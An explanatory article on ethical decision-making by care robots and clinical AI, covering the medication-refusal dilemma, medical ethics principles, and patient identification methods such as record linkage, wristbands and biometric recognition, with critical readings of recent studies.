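# Ethical decisions by robots and automated systems in clinical care: knowing who the patient is and what history they bring

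## What machines do in clinics and the decisions they meet

Hospitals, clinics and care homes use a growing range of machines that work on or around patients with little human steering. Some carry things, some talk, and some consist only of software that advises a doctor. Most of what they do raises no moral question that an engineer could not settle in advance. Sooner or later, though, a machine that deals with sick people runs into a choice that a nurse would recognise as an ethical one, such as whether to press a patient who has refused something, or whether to tell a doctor what the patient would rather keep private. Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave towards people in such moments. (Roboethics, its neighbour, asks how people should behave towards robots.)

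Early work on the medical side of the field focused on robots. Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for good health*, reviewed writing on the ethics of AI in health up to 2018 and included 103 records. Of these, 48 discussed care robots and 36 discussed diagnostic software. Care robots are physical machines that help look after patients or residents, and they range from delivery carts to talking assistants. Chatbots that can hold a long medical conversation came later, so many of the standard examples still feature a robot at a bedside. In the best known example, a patient refuses medicine brought by a robot.

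### Four kinds of machine

Delivery robots, the most ordinary kind, drive themselves along corridors carrying specimens, drugs or equipment. The trade-news site PYMNTS reported in autumn 2026 that HCA Florida JFK Hospital was using robots from Relay Robotics for such deliveries, and that Hancock Health in Indiana had extended a specimen route to an outpatient building. The robots are meant to save staff walking time. Clara Quakenbush, a medical assistant at Hancock's cancer centre, used to spend at least 90 minutes a day on 10 to 15 trips to the laboratory, according to a press release from the company that supplies the robots. The robots travel unaccompanied, but a member of staff normally receives the drugs and takes them from there. On 30 September, NEURA Robotics launched a hospital robot that moves only empty beds, so most of the questions that follow don't apply to it.

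A socially assistive robot helps patients by talking to them, reminding them and encouraging them, without physically handling them. Typical jobs include reminding a forgetful patient to drink something or go to an appointment. When alone with a patient, the robot can greet them, give information and reminders, and record their answers, and a nurse decides what to do about those answers.

Advisory software takes in a record or an image and returns a warning, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis, which a clinician follows or ignores. It has no body, and only its calculation runs unsupervised, but a warning that nobody ever questions can amount to a decision.

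The limits are least settled for language-model assistants, which run on systems trained on text to interpret and produce language. They draft notes, summarise records and answer patients' questions. A draft note isn't final until a doctor signs it, but a chatbot may answer a patient at night with nobody monitoring the conversation, and the same underlying model can do both jobs. What it may do alone depends on the hospital, the product and the country. As a rule, at the end of 2026, machines in all four groups move objects and information by themselves while a person decides on treatment, though this rule is hardest to keep for language models.

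### Alter-Ego in Milan

The Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa built Alter-Ego, a humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall. Since April 2026 the Maugeri hospital in Milan has been testing it on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The robot rolls on two wheels and has expressive eyebrows. Its arm joints can vary in stiffness to make it safer around fragile people, and its hands can pass an object or work a door handle.

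According to IIT, the robot works in two broad ways. In remote mode, a clinician wears a visor, holds a joystick, looks through the robot's cameras and speaks through it, for instance to hold a follow-up visit. In semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, the robot welcomes patients, gives basic information, accompanies them around the hospital and administers simple scales, such as the visual analogue scale, on which patients mark how bad their pain is. The developers are also considering patients' return home, a stage that the hospital's neurologist Rachele Piras regards as critical for them. In its English text, IIT describes home assistance "trials" at the hospital, while the University of Pisa describes "simulations", which seems the safer word.

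The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), a news-agency report from June, describes the robot at work. Daniel Senna, a 31-year-old patient in a wheelchair, enters his pain level on a screen on the robot's chest, and the score goes straight to the nurses. The robot can also bring a bottle of water or guide someone to treatment. An operator was controlling it remotely at the time, but it was meant to work autonomously from July.

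Later coverage does not confirm that the autonomous phase planned for July took place, and no results from it have been published. Sky TG24's *Health, un robot umanoide per i pazienti con SLA* (2 August 2026) described a trial in progress and good acceptance among users, but it gave no figures and did not mention the July phase. La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale* (17 November 2026) placed the pilot in Milan and at a second site, Montescano. It listed autonomous operation among the robot's modes, but IIT had already done so before the summer.

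In June the robot greeted Senna with "Hi Dani". A human operator can know who Dani is, what he was like yesterday and whether he looks worse today. Without an operator, the robot has to get this information from another source.

The hospital does not let the robot hand out medicines. "No one has considered directly delegating the administration of pills", Piras told the agency. The fuller French text, Boursorama's *Un robot avec sourcils et mains, à la rencontre des patients* (2026), includes her explanation that staff have reserved contact with the patient for professional and family carers, and that nurses check many things while they hand out medicines, including whether the person has heard properly and whether everything is going as it should. The robot's hand can hold a water bottle, so it could presumably hold a paper cup of tablets, but the nurse also uses the tablet round to examine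 the patient. ALS often weakens speech and swallowing, and a nurse who watches the patient swallow may notice a new cough or a slurred answer that a pain score would not record.

### The patient who refuses

*Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015) collects some twenty chapters on what might follow if a hospital handed work to machines. The philosopher Tatjana Kochetkova opens the first chapter with a patient who reacts angrily when she is reminded to take her regular medication during her favourite television programme. The scene comes from work by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who programmed NAO, a small commercial humanoid robot, to bring a patient tablets and say that it was time to take them. If the patient did not take them, the robot was to report this to the doctor in charge.

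The procedure is complete, but it is rather crude as nursing. What the robot should do depends on facts the story leaves out.

The patient may be refusing tablets that aren't hers. If they belong to the woman in the next bed, the refusal has prevented an accident. The robot should then stop and fetch a nurse, because any skill it has at persuasion makes the patient more likely to take the wrong tablets.

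If the pills are hers, the harm in refusing them depends on her medical history. A vitamin pill and an epilepsy drug can look alike on a tray, but skipping the vitamin does next to nothing, while skipping the epilepsy drug may cause a seizure. Her record might show that the drug made her ill last month, or that she and her doctor agreed last week that she could leave it out. In that second case, the robot is making the mistake.

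Her state this evening also matters. A person who is cross about an interruption will often take the tablet when the programme ends. A person with a high fever who no longer knows where she is may not understand what she is refusing. Clinicians weigh such a refusal differently because she may lack decisional capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate a treatment choice. In his chapter in the same collection, Johan Hoorn considers a harder case, asking whether a care robot should obey every command given by a patient with advanced dementia.

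A machine could have all of these facts right and still lack an answer about what to do. Suppose the patient is clear-headed, the drug is moderately important, and she wants to be left alone until ten o'clock. One good nurse would come back at ten, while another would politely press her once first. They agree on every fact but differ on how much a person's wishes count against a modest medical benefit. Kochetkova thinks that a second reminder may bring the patient more displeasure than good if the illness is not too dangerous, but that if skipping the dose is serious, the robot must remind her and, if necessary, notify the doctor. Few people would disagree with either judgment, but in the cases between them, someone has to decide how serious skipping the dose must be before the robot is required to act.

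### Principles and duties

Medical ethics commonly describes that disagreement using four principles, which the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in the 1970s and medical schools still teach. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, which here means getting an effective drug into her. Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm her, whether through the wrong tablet or needless distress. Respect for autonomy is the duty to let her make her own informed choices. Justice is the duty to share benefits and burdens fairly among patients. It applies in the refusal case because a robot arguing with one patient can't visit the others at the same time. Kochetkova gives a more everyday example, in which several patients share a television and a robot that changes the channel has to consider their conflicting wishes and how often each has had their way before.

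Autonomy is the newest of the four principles. For most of medicine's history, doctors decided what was best and told the patient afterwards. Kochetkova dates the broad move to shared decisions from about 1960, as the public became better educated and medical knowledge became easier to get. Because of that history, a refusal counts as the patient's decision, and a robot's designers cannot simply treat it as an obstacle to giving the drug.

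The four principles often conflict, so they cannot all be absolute. Beauchamp and Childress treat them as prima facie duties, an idea from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case, and even then it keeps some force. A nurse who rightly insists on the epilepsy drug still owes the patient an explanation, and perhaps an apology for the spoiled programme. Ross gave no fixed ranking of duties and no formula for weighing them, but left that to judgement in each case. People can decide this way, but a programmer has to give the program weights or a procedure that produces them.

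The Andersons accept the challenge in their chapter for van Rysewyk and Pontier. They identify the ethically relevant features of each possible action, treat these as duties to maximise or minimise, and derive a principle for deciding between them. Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas object that there is no special reason to base the principle on duties. They built an alternative on act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the happiness it brings about, and it reached the same verdict in the Andersons' medical case. The objection is fair, because a case on which both theories agree cannot show which one a hospital should use.

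### How much ethics to put in a machine

James Moor, an American philosopher of computing, distinguished four ways in which a machine can have to do with ethics at all:

- An *ethical-impact agent* has moral consequences and nothing more. A street camera that deters a thief is one.
- An *implicit ethical agent* behaves safely because its designers arranged for it to. Autopilots and cash machines belong here, and so does a hospital cart that brakes when someone steps in front of it.
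- An *explicit ethical agent* applies principles to the situation and picks an action. Moor's comparison is that it can "do ethics like a computer can play chess".
- A *full ethical agent* has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), and is accountable for its acts. Adult human beings are the usual example.

The NAO robot that reports every untaken tablet to the doctor is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers made the only moral choice in advance. A robot that weighed the patient's wish to watch a television programme against the risk of a seizure would be an explicit one. Alter-Ego in remote mode is arguably neither, because a human operator makes the decisions.

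Kochetkova argues that medical robots should be explicit agents but not full agents, because full agents would have rights. A hospital would need their consent before giving them dull or dangerous work, which would remove the reason for buying them. This argument is about what robots are for, and it does not show that an explicit agent would judge a refusal well.

Programmers can build an explicit agent in two basic ways. Working top-down, they choose a moral theory or a list of principles and write it into the program as rules for selecting actions. For the refusal case, a rule might have the robot withdraw and return in thirty minutes if a missed dose carries little risk, and otherwise call a nurse. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, but it may fail in situations its author did not foresee. Kochetkova warns that a robot's behaviour might be random outside its programmed description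 of good conduct. Working bottom-up, programmers supply examples, or let the machine try things and then approve or disapprove, until it develops its own pattern of response. A machine that had learned from a thousand recorded refusals might cope with an unforeseen patient better than any rule, but it would also pick up the habits of the ward that supplied them. If the nurses there gave up quickly on patients who shouted, the machine would too, and nobody could trace the fault to a particular line in the program.

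Many designers combine the two. Van Rysewyk and Pontier's own system, Silicon Coppélia, uses utilitarian reasoning, deontology (the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences) and reasoning from earlier cases. Its choices matched those of medical professionals in six clinical simulations. Six simulations is a small sample, and agreement does not show that the choices were right, because the professionals could all be wrong. Mark Waser, another contributor to van Rysewyk and Pontier's volume, combines the two differently, with decision rules set from the top down and the information they use supplied from the bottom up. He adds that the machine must be able to recognise cases beyond its competence and call for a specialist. Handing a case to a human member of staff in this way is called escalation.

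Kochetkova's proposal for the present depends heavily on that last ability. She would confine medical machines to "consensus cases", those on which the professions already agree, and leave the rest to people. She thinks most care situations are of this kind, and she may well be right. But the refusal at first looks like one of them. The robot cannot tell from an angry remark about a television programme whether the refusal is an ordinary nuisance or the first sign of confusion. To escalate at the right moment, it must already understand a good deal about the patient.

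Care ethicists would question the whole exercise of weighing. Their approach, which grew out of work by the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the 1980s, starts from the relationship between a person who needs care and a person who gives it, and gives general principles a secondary place at most. Above all, carers must pay attention to the particular patient and be ready to change course according to how she responds. On this view, the angry patient is speaking to someone, and much depends on whether that person knows her, how they answer, and whether she will trust them tomorrow. Her anger is therefore not a problem with a correct output. Mark Coeckelbergh similarly argues in *Machine Medical Ethics* that good health care lies in the practised skill with which carers engage with patients. He would judge a new machine partly by whether it leads carers to work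 less carefully. By that standard, a robot could deliver every tablet to the right patient on time and still leave the ward worse off if the nurses it relieved no longer watched their patients take them.

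## Matching a patient to the right record

Patient identification means linking the person present to the right record and the right intended treatment. A wrong-patient error happens when an order, treatment or note meant for one patient reaches another person or another person's record. Suppose the patient who refused the robot's tablets was right, and they were meant for the woman in the next bed. The robot cannot discover this by looking at the tablets. It has only a bed number, a name and a record number, which a person or program had earlier assigned to the patient who refused them.

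Misidentifying a patient can be fatal. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because they had opened someone else's record and read a do-not-resuscitate order in it. In another case, a surgeon removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as the patient due for the operation. The team at the cardiac arrest was trying to do what the patient wanted, and better moral reasoning would not have helped, because they were working from the wrong record.

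In 2014 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal office, first published its SAFER guides to the safe use of electronic health records. Since 2022, hospitals in a Medicare and Medicaid payment programme have had to assess themselves against the guides every year. The revised guide, *Patient Identification* (2025), makes 14 recommendations and grades each one. "Strong" means that studies have linked the practice to improvement, though not necessarily in randomised trials. "Medium" means that theSUPPORT comes from common sense, expert opinion or reports of accidents. The recommendations cover registration, ordering and bedside care, and identification fails in different ways at each stage.

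### Registration

At registration, a clerk or a program must find the patient's existing record or establish that she has none. If the search misses her record, she gets a duplicate, and the allergy noted in the original goes unread. If the search selects someone else's record, the two patients' histories are combined in one file, called an overlay. Either error can distort a later judgement about her refusal of a drug, because a duplicate may omit that the drug made her ill last month, and an overlay may include another patient's bad reaction.

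ONC recommends a master patient index, a single list of everyone an organisation treats, which staff search before they create a record. It also recommends software that compares names by sound as well as spelling, and record numbers with a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits so that most typing errors produce an invalid number. These recommendations all get a medium grade. The only "required" item is a process for giving temporary identities to people who cannot register normally, such as newborns without names and unconscious accident victims.

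In *Perceptions and attitudes of healthcare workers*, Kaggwa, Sekandi and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten doctors and nurses at a hospital in Kampala. The interviews show how duplicate records arise. Patients share names, or come back two years later with a new phone number, and staff who can't find the old file open another. Children's records are often filed under a parent's name.

It is much less clear how common duplicates are. The usual figure is 5 to 10 per cent of hospital records. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) repeats it, but the paper's reference leads back to a 2009 survey of healthcare organisations in a single metropolitan area, the Twin Cities of Minnesota. Kaggwa and colleagues cite an "industry standard" of 8 to 10 per cent for misidentification, from a 2016 report that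 polled executives for their opinions; 64 per cent claimed that errors were more frequent than that. AAPC, a trade body for medical coders, reports that an older analysis by the patient-safety organisation ECRI traced 13 per cent of the wrong-patient errors it examined to duplicates made at registration.

### How a program decides that two records are one person

Record linkage means using a computer to decide whether two records belong to the same person. A simple program requires every field to match exactly, so it fails to link the old and new records of anyone who has moved house. The common alternative, probabilistic linkage, treats each field as evidence and goes back to a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter.

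Each field has two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people marry and move, and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. A field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score if it agrees and log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative, if it disagrees. The score is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records match.

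Take two records that agree on surname, birth date and sex but give different addresses. With invented but plausible probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 |
| Birth date | agrees | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 |
| Address | disagrees | 0.7 | 0.001 | −1.74 |
| Total | | | | +19.08 |

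Birth date provides most of the evidence for a match, because strangers rarely share one. Agreement on sex adds very little, because half of all pairs of strangers also agree on it, but a disagreement would have counted 5.6 bits against a match.

A score of 19.1 bits means that this pattern is about 554,000 times more likely if the two records belong to one person than if they belong to two. If the index holds a million people and only one of them is the patient, the odds before any comparison were about one in a million. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.55 to 1, a probability of roughly 36 per cent, so the records more likely belong to different people. Counting gives the same result, because among a million strangers about 0.5 on average will show this pattern by chance, while the patient's own record will show it only 28 per cent of the time, mostly because addresses usually agree.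 If the address had also agreed, the total would have been 30.3 bits and the probability 99.9 per cent.

Matching programs commonly score how likely two records are to belong to the same patient, then apply two cut-offs. They accept pairs above the upper cut-off, reject pairs below the lower one and send the rest to a clerk. ONC recommends manual review for very similar records that fail to match because details are missing. Raising the cut-offs reduces the harm from mixing different patients' histories but increases the harm from splitting one patient's history across several records.

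The sum is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that for two different people, agreement on one field does not change the chance of agreement on the next. Twins are nearly the worst case. Twin sisters living at home share a surname, birth date, sex and address, and the program counts these as four separate coincidences although being twins explains them all. The four matches total 30.3 bits. Suppose first names agree 90 per cent of the time for the same person and 1 per cent for strangers. The sisters' different first names then subtract only 3.3 bits, and the program still calculates a 99 per cent chance that they are the same person. ONC therefore wants a multiple-birth flag on the record from the start, to prevent a later merger.

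Common surnames cause a milder version of the same problem. The *u* of 0.01 is an average over all names. In a town where one person in ten has the same surname, agreement on that surname adds 3.2 bits instead of 6.6, and the 36 per cent in the example drops to about 5 per cent. Some programs correct for this by giving each surname its own *u*. The fields still aren't independent, though, because people who share a surname are often relatives or members of one community, so they are more likely than other people to share an address or a first name too.

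### Whom the matching misses

Barboi and colleagues tested a Fellegi-Sunter program on four sets of records from Indiana: a statewide exchange of hospital and clinic registrations, newborn screening records, the federal file of reported deaths, and a county's infectious-disease reports. Two reviewers compared 62,000 pairs of records by hand and agreed on 96.1 per cent, with a third reviewer settling disagreements. The researchers checked the program against the reviewers' decisions, separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

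Sensitivity, the share of true pairs that the program found, ran from 0.70 to 0.97 across age groups and from 0.85 to 0.99 across ethnic groups. In the age group with the lowest sensitivity, the program missed three true pairs in ten. For race, the paper gives two ranges, 0.85 to 0.99 in the abstract and 0.58 to 0.99 in the results. The second is hard to believe because the lowest *F*₁-score by race is 0.85. That score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of declared matches that are correct, so a sensitivity of 0.58 could not produce a score above 0.73.

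These ranges reflect differences between datasets as well as between groups, so they do not measure a gap between, say, Black and white patients. The clearest differences were between datasets. The program did worst on the newborn records and on links to the death file. It did worse on the newborn records than on the statewide exchange for Asian, Black and white patients alike. Its results varied most for pairs of records with missing or conflicting entries.

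The researchers argue that ethnic minorities, immigrants and people without stable housing suffer most, because their details are more often missing or inconsistent. This is plausible, and earlier work they cite supports it, but their own data are poorly suited to testing it. They counted a pair of records towards a racial or ethnic group only if both records had the same entry. In the statewide exchange, about half the pairs did not meet this condition for ethnicity, only 275 pairs were Hispanic, and only 30 were Native American. The comparison therefore left out people whose race or ethnicity was not recorded, who may well be the hardest to match.

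### Placing an order

Even when the records are in order, a doctor can open the wrong one. Counting these errors used to depend on people reporting their own mistakes. The better method now, called retract-and-reorder, automatically searches the record system's logs for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes.

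The measure's developers first ran it on a year of orders at one academic medical centre and found 5,246 such events, or 58 per 100,000 orders. One hospitalised patient in 37 had an order placed in error. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report a larger count in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. Clinicians in their health system placed 21.4 million orders in 2018, of which 11,537 were wrong-patient events, about 54 per 100,000, although this count allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation.

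*Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports a positive predictive value of 76.2 per cent for the measure, so nearly a quarter of the events it flags are false alarms. The measure also finds only the mistakes that clinicians noticed and fixed, because an order that nobody caught leaves no cancellation in the log. Those uncaught orders are the ones that reach patients. The often repeated estimate of 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States is a projection from a rate of under one in a thousand and the national volume of orders.

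Interruptions seem to be the main cause of wrong-patient orders. One study in the review by Garrod and colleagues attributed over 80 per cent of these errors to interruptions and 10 per cent to picking a neighbouring line from a list. A clinician told interviewers that colleagues see a doctor sitting at a computer and take it as a chance to ask questions.

The older SAFER guide advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one record at a time, but this didn't reduce wrong-patient errors in a randomised trial. The trial limited 3,356 clinicians in New York to either one open record or four. Errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. Clinicians who could open four records mostly used one anyway, so the trial was a weaker test than its size suggests. Error rates differed far more by setting, with about 185 per 100,000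 sessions on inpatient wards and 8 in outpatient clinics. Weatherford and colleagues dropped the advice, noting that doctors had got round such limits by borrowing a colleague's log-in.

For this step, the new guide strongly recommends shorter patient lists with visibly distinct names, and a photograph of the patient on the screen. Two large studies support the use of photographs. In a Boston emergency department, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, found, across 2.56 million orders, 133 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 per cent lower odds of such events with photographs among child inpatients in three American hospitals, after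 adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and wards.

Neither study assigned photographs at random. In Boston, the sickest patients were the least likely to have one, and in the children's hospitals, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to have one. The children's hospitals took no photographs of babies under six months, so the newborns whom linkage programs match badly also lack this protection. But the two studies found effects of similar size, and the Boston hospital spent less than $1,600 on equipment, so the case for photographs is good even without a randomized trial.

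That case involves human doctors, however, and a photograph works because a doctor can see that it doesn't show the patient they have in mind. A photograph doesn't help software that places orders unless the software can compare it with the patient.

### At the bedside

Hospitals already have a bedside check that a machine could use. At registration the patient receives a wristband with her name, her birth date and a barcode. Before giving a drug or drawing blood, the nurse asks her to state her name and birth date and scans the band so that software can compare it with the order. Radio tags can replace the barcode. ONC grades wristband scanning as strong and biometrics, such as palm-vein or face recognition, as medium.

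Weatherford and colleagues' most concrete evidence for scanning comes from blood samples. "Wrong blood in tube" errors, in which a tube labelled for one patient contains another's blood, were less than a third as common at facilities with electronic identification as at those that checked by hand. But this was not a randomised trial, and facilities that buy scanners may be more careful in other ways. Some staff also bypass the check by printing a spare copy of the wristband and scanning it away from the bed. The software accepts the scan even though it doesn't confirm who the patient is.

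A robot with a built-in scanner would have no reason to take that shortcut, but it would have trouble scanning a band under a blanket or on the arm of someone who pulls away. In the refusal case, a successful scan would show that the tablets match the record number on the patient's wrist, which rules out a simple mix-up with the next bed. But the clerk could still have given her the wrong band, or the doctor could have had the wrong record open when ordering the drug.

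One reason to keep asking patients to identify themselves aloud is that a clear-headed patient may notice an error made before the scan. If she says "those aren't mine" after a correct scan, the robot should fetch a nurse. Many patients cannot help in this way. Someone with advanced ALS may be unable to say her name, and someone with dementia may answer to any name.

### AI tools and the wrong record

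Documented cases since 2025 of an AI tool writing or acting in the wrong patient's record are hard to find. The nearest published incidents concern false content. Fortune reported in July 2025 on false diagnoses involving a British patient and a tool made by Anima Health. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, from August 2026, describes a note-taking program that dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination" in the right patient's record, so the patient was told of nerve damage the test had not found. A false diagnosis can also come from another person's file, and the patient would have trouble telling which kind of error had occurred.

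The shortage of cases is weak evidence of safety. Spector and colleagues reasonably exclude computer-generated orders from their search, because the method depends on a person noticing a mistake and correcting it. A program that ordered a drug for the wrong patient would probably not cancel the order minutes later, so the best existing measure of wrong-patient orders would miss the error.

The usual safeguard is human review. According to a statement quoted in Fortune, Anima's tool only suggests codes and a summary, and a person must check every document before anyone acts on it. Such checks are better at catching wrong content than a wrong patient. A reviewer can judge whether a summary of a diabetic's care makes sense, but the same summary would make just as much sense in another diabetic's file. ONC warns that clinicians often fail to notice when they have selected the wrong patient. There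 is little reason to expect them to do better when a program has already filed the draft under a name.

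## Recognising a patient by face, fingerprint or voice

A wristband helps only if the right patient is wearing it. A biometric is a bodily feature used to recognise someone, such as a face, fingerprint, iris or voice. A patient can't lose it or swap it with a neighbour, so it ought to link her to her record more reliably. However, ONC's guide rates the evidence for biometrics lower than the evidence for wristband scanning.

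Recognition begins with enrolment, in which a camera or scanner records the feature and a member of staff links the recording to the patient's name and record. Software reduces the recording to a template, a list of numbers that describes the feature. When the patient returns, the software makes a new list and calculates a comparison score, which measures how alike the two lists are. Two recordings of one face are never identical, because light, angle and expression change, so the designers must set a threshold above which a score counts as a match.

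In a false match, the system mistakes one person for another, while in a false non-match it fails to recognise someone who is enrolled. Raising the match threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, and the right balance depends on what the machine will do next. If a robot bringing tablets fails to recognise the patient, a nurse has to walk over to the bed. If it mistakes the patient for someone else, she may get another person's epilepsy drug, so the threshold should be high. A high threshold is riskier for an unconscious man with a penicillin allergy, because if the system fails to recognise him, nobody sees his allergy warning.

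Changing the match threshold cannot fix an enrolment error. If a clerk photographs a patient while another patient's record is open, later scans of the person photographed will closely match the image in that record and bring up the wrong history every time.

### Checking a name or searching for one

In the refusal case, the order already names the patient, so the robot only has to compare the face in front of it with that one person's template. This is called verification. When nobody knows the patient's name, the software has to compare the face with every template it holds. This is called identification, and it is much harder to do safely.

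Suppose that a comparison between two different people produces a false match with probability *f*. The chance of avoiding one is 1−*f*, and the chance of avoiding one in *N* independent comparisons is (1−*f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1−(1−*f*)^*N*. With an illustrative *f* of one in 100,000, it grows like this:

| People enrolled | Chance of at least one false match |
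|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 30 (a ward) | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

To make a search of 100,000 people as safe as a search of the ward, *f* would have to fall to about three in a billion. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because relatives look alike. Identical twins can cause problems for face recognition, much as they do for record linkage.

The table describes a search for someone who isn't enrolled, so any match is false. If the patient is enrolled, their own template will normally score higher than a stranger's, so software that picks the best match will usually pick the right one.

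Verification is also safer because a false match can do harm only if the wrong person is in the bed. If that happens in one delivery in 1,000, and *f* is again one in 100,000, the robot will confirm a wrong patient about once in 100 million deliveries. A robot carrying a particular patient's tablets therefore has no good reason to compare the face in front of it with those of every patient in the hospital.

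### Paramedics with a face-recognition app

Misra, Cabeceiras and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Prehospital Facial Recognition Technology* that between 178,000 and 689,000 unidentified patients came to American emergency departments in 2018. Ambulance crews bring in most such patients, so the researchers tested whether a face-recognition app would help paramedics.

A trial in May and June 2022 randomly assigned 99 firefighter-paramedics from one Miami service to two groups. Each paramedic entered a simulated home and found an elderly person, played by an actor, who was alone and shivering with a fever of nearly 39°C. The patient followed instructions but answered "I don't know" to every question about identity. In the script, the patient had urosepsis (a urinary infection that has set off a dangerous reaction throughout the body), Alzheimer's disease and a penicillin allergy, and had recently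 stayed at the University of Miami Hospital.

Every paramedic carried a tablet with the app and had three minutes of training, but nobody had to use it. For the experimental group, the researchers had loaded the actor's photograph and invented history into the database. For the control group they had not, so a scan found nothing. They analysed 90 of the encounters:

| Outcome | Record in database (48) | No record (42) |
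|---|---|---|
| Identified the patient | 40 (83.3%) | 9 (21.4%) |
| Found important medical information | 30 (62.5%) | 4 (9.5%) |
| Chose the patient's preferred hospital | 27 (56.3%) | 10 (23.8%) |

The paper reports a *p*-value of .02 for the choice of hospital, but its confidence interval implies about .002, so the evidence for this difference is stronger than the reported value suggests. Even so, over four in ten paramedics in the experimental group took the patient somewhere else. They may have done so out of habit, since the service's rule was to use a different hospital when a patient expressed no preference.

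Treatment decisions did not differ significantly between the groups, though the paper gives no figures for them. Misra and colleagues had not expected this result. They think the paramedics recognised sepsis and followed their usual protocol whether or not they knew who the patient was. The protocol did not include antibiotics, so knowing about the penicillin allergy could not change what the paramedics did. That knowledge could have mattered in a service that gives antibiotics in the ambulance, or later at the hospital.

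The main result is weaker than it appears, because the researchers asked the paramedics whether they had identified the patient without checking their answers. Nine controls said they had, although the scenario gave them no way to learn the name. If a fifth of the people without the information claimed success, some of the 40 in the other group may have done so too. The control group also lost eight paramedics after randomisation, while the experimental group lost one, but this matters less because the control figure would have been only 34 per cent even if all eight had identified the patient.

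The trial did not test for wrong matches, which is a more serious gap for anyone planning to use such an app. Every patient in the experimental group was in the database, but many real patients would not be. The paper cites earlier clinical work in which face recognition had a specificity of 96.7 per cent, meaning it wrongly accepted 3.3 per cent of non-matching cases. If that were the error rate for each comparison, a search of 30 people would produce at least one false match about 63 per cent of the time.

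To guard against this, the app applies a threshold, shows the paramedic both the new photograph and the enrolled one, and lists an emergency contact who can confirm the identity. These checks may well catch most errors, but they rely on a hurried paramedic comparing a grey, feverish face with a photograph taken when the patient was well. A paramedic who accepts a wrong match could act on a stranger's record, as the team at the cardiac arrest did.

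### Fingerprints in Lisbon

Fingerprints avoid some of the trouble with lighting and expression. *Fingerprint-Based Patient Identification Technology* (Schroers, del Rio Oliva and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 test of a system from the Spanish company Heuristik at a Lisbon hospital's simulation centre. The researchers enrolled 12 people acting as patients, taking two fingerprints from each hand. Staff then scanned some of them again in mock admission, outpatient, preoperative and postoperative settings, and every identification was correct. Seven staff members gave the system an average usability score of 87 out of 100, compared with a usual score of about 68.

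A perfect score from 12 people is weak evidence, because a system that failed to recognise more than a fifth of all patients would still get 12 successes in a row about one time in 20. Schroers and colleagues did not record how many attempts each scan took, or the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, so a finger that worked on the third try could count as a success. Searching a database of 12 people is also far easier than searching a hospital's. Volunteers needed usable fingerprints to take part, and the company that makes the system is among the authors' affiliations. The researchers call for tests with damaged fingerprints and in real clinics. So far, the pilot shows that staff can operate the scanner and like it.

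### The robot in Bogotá

The best evidence on robots recognising real patients over several months comes from a heart clinic in Bogotá. *Personalised socially assistive robot for cardiac rehabilitation* (Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-and-a-half-year study of patients who exercised on a treadmill there, normally twice a week for 18 weeks, after a heart attack, heart surgery or a similar problem. The study compared three conditions. In the control condition, sensors measured the patient's heart rate and gait, and a tablet displayed the results. In the second, a NAO robot, the model the Andersons used for medication reminders, also encouraged the patient, corrected their posture and called staff if their heart rate rose too high. In the third, the robot also recognised the patient, used their name and compared the session with the previous one.

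The researchers recruited 43 patients, but only 26 finished: nine controls, 11 with the ordinary robot and six with the personalised one. In an earlier analysis, *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World* (2021), Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues had found 13.3 per cent better adherence with the ordinary robot than without one. With 15 patients in each group, that is presumably a difference of two people. The personalised condition started two years after the others, and the pandemic cut it short in March 2020, so the study could not establish whether being recognised kept patients coming.

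The robot combined five cues to recognise someone. A tablet camera took a picture, and the robot's software compared the face with those it knew and estimated the person's gender, age and height. The fifth cue was the time of day and week, since patients had regular appointments. A Bayesian network then used all five cues to calculate the probability that the person was each known patient, much like the calculation for record linkage. The robot identified the person as the most probable patient only if the gap between the two highest probabilities, multiplied by the number of known patients, exceeded a threshold. Otherwise it treated the person as new.

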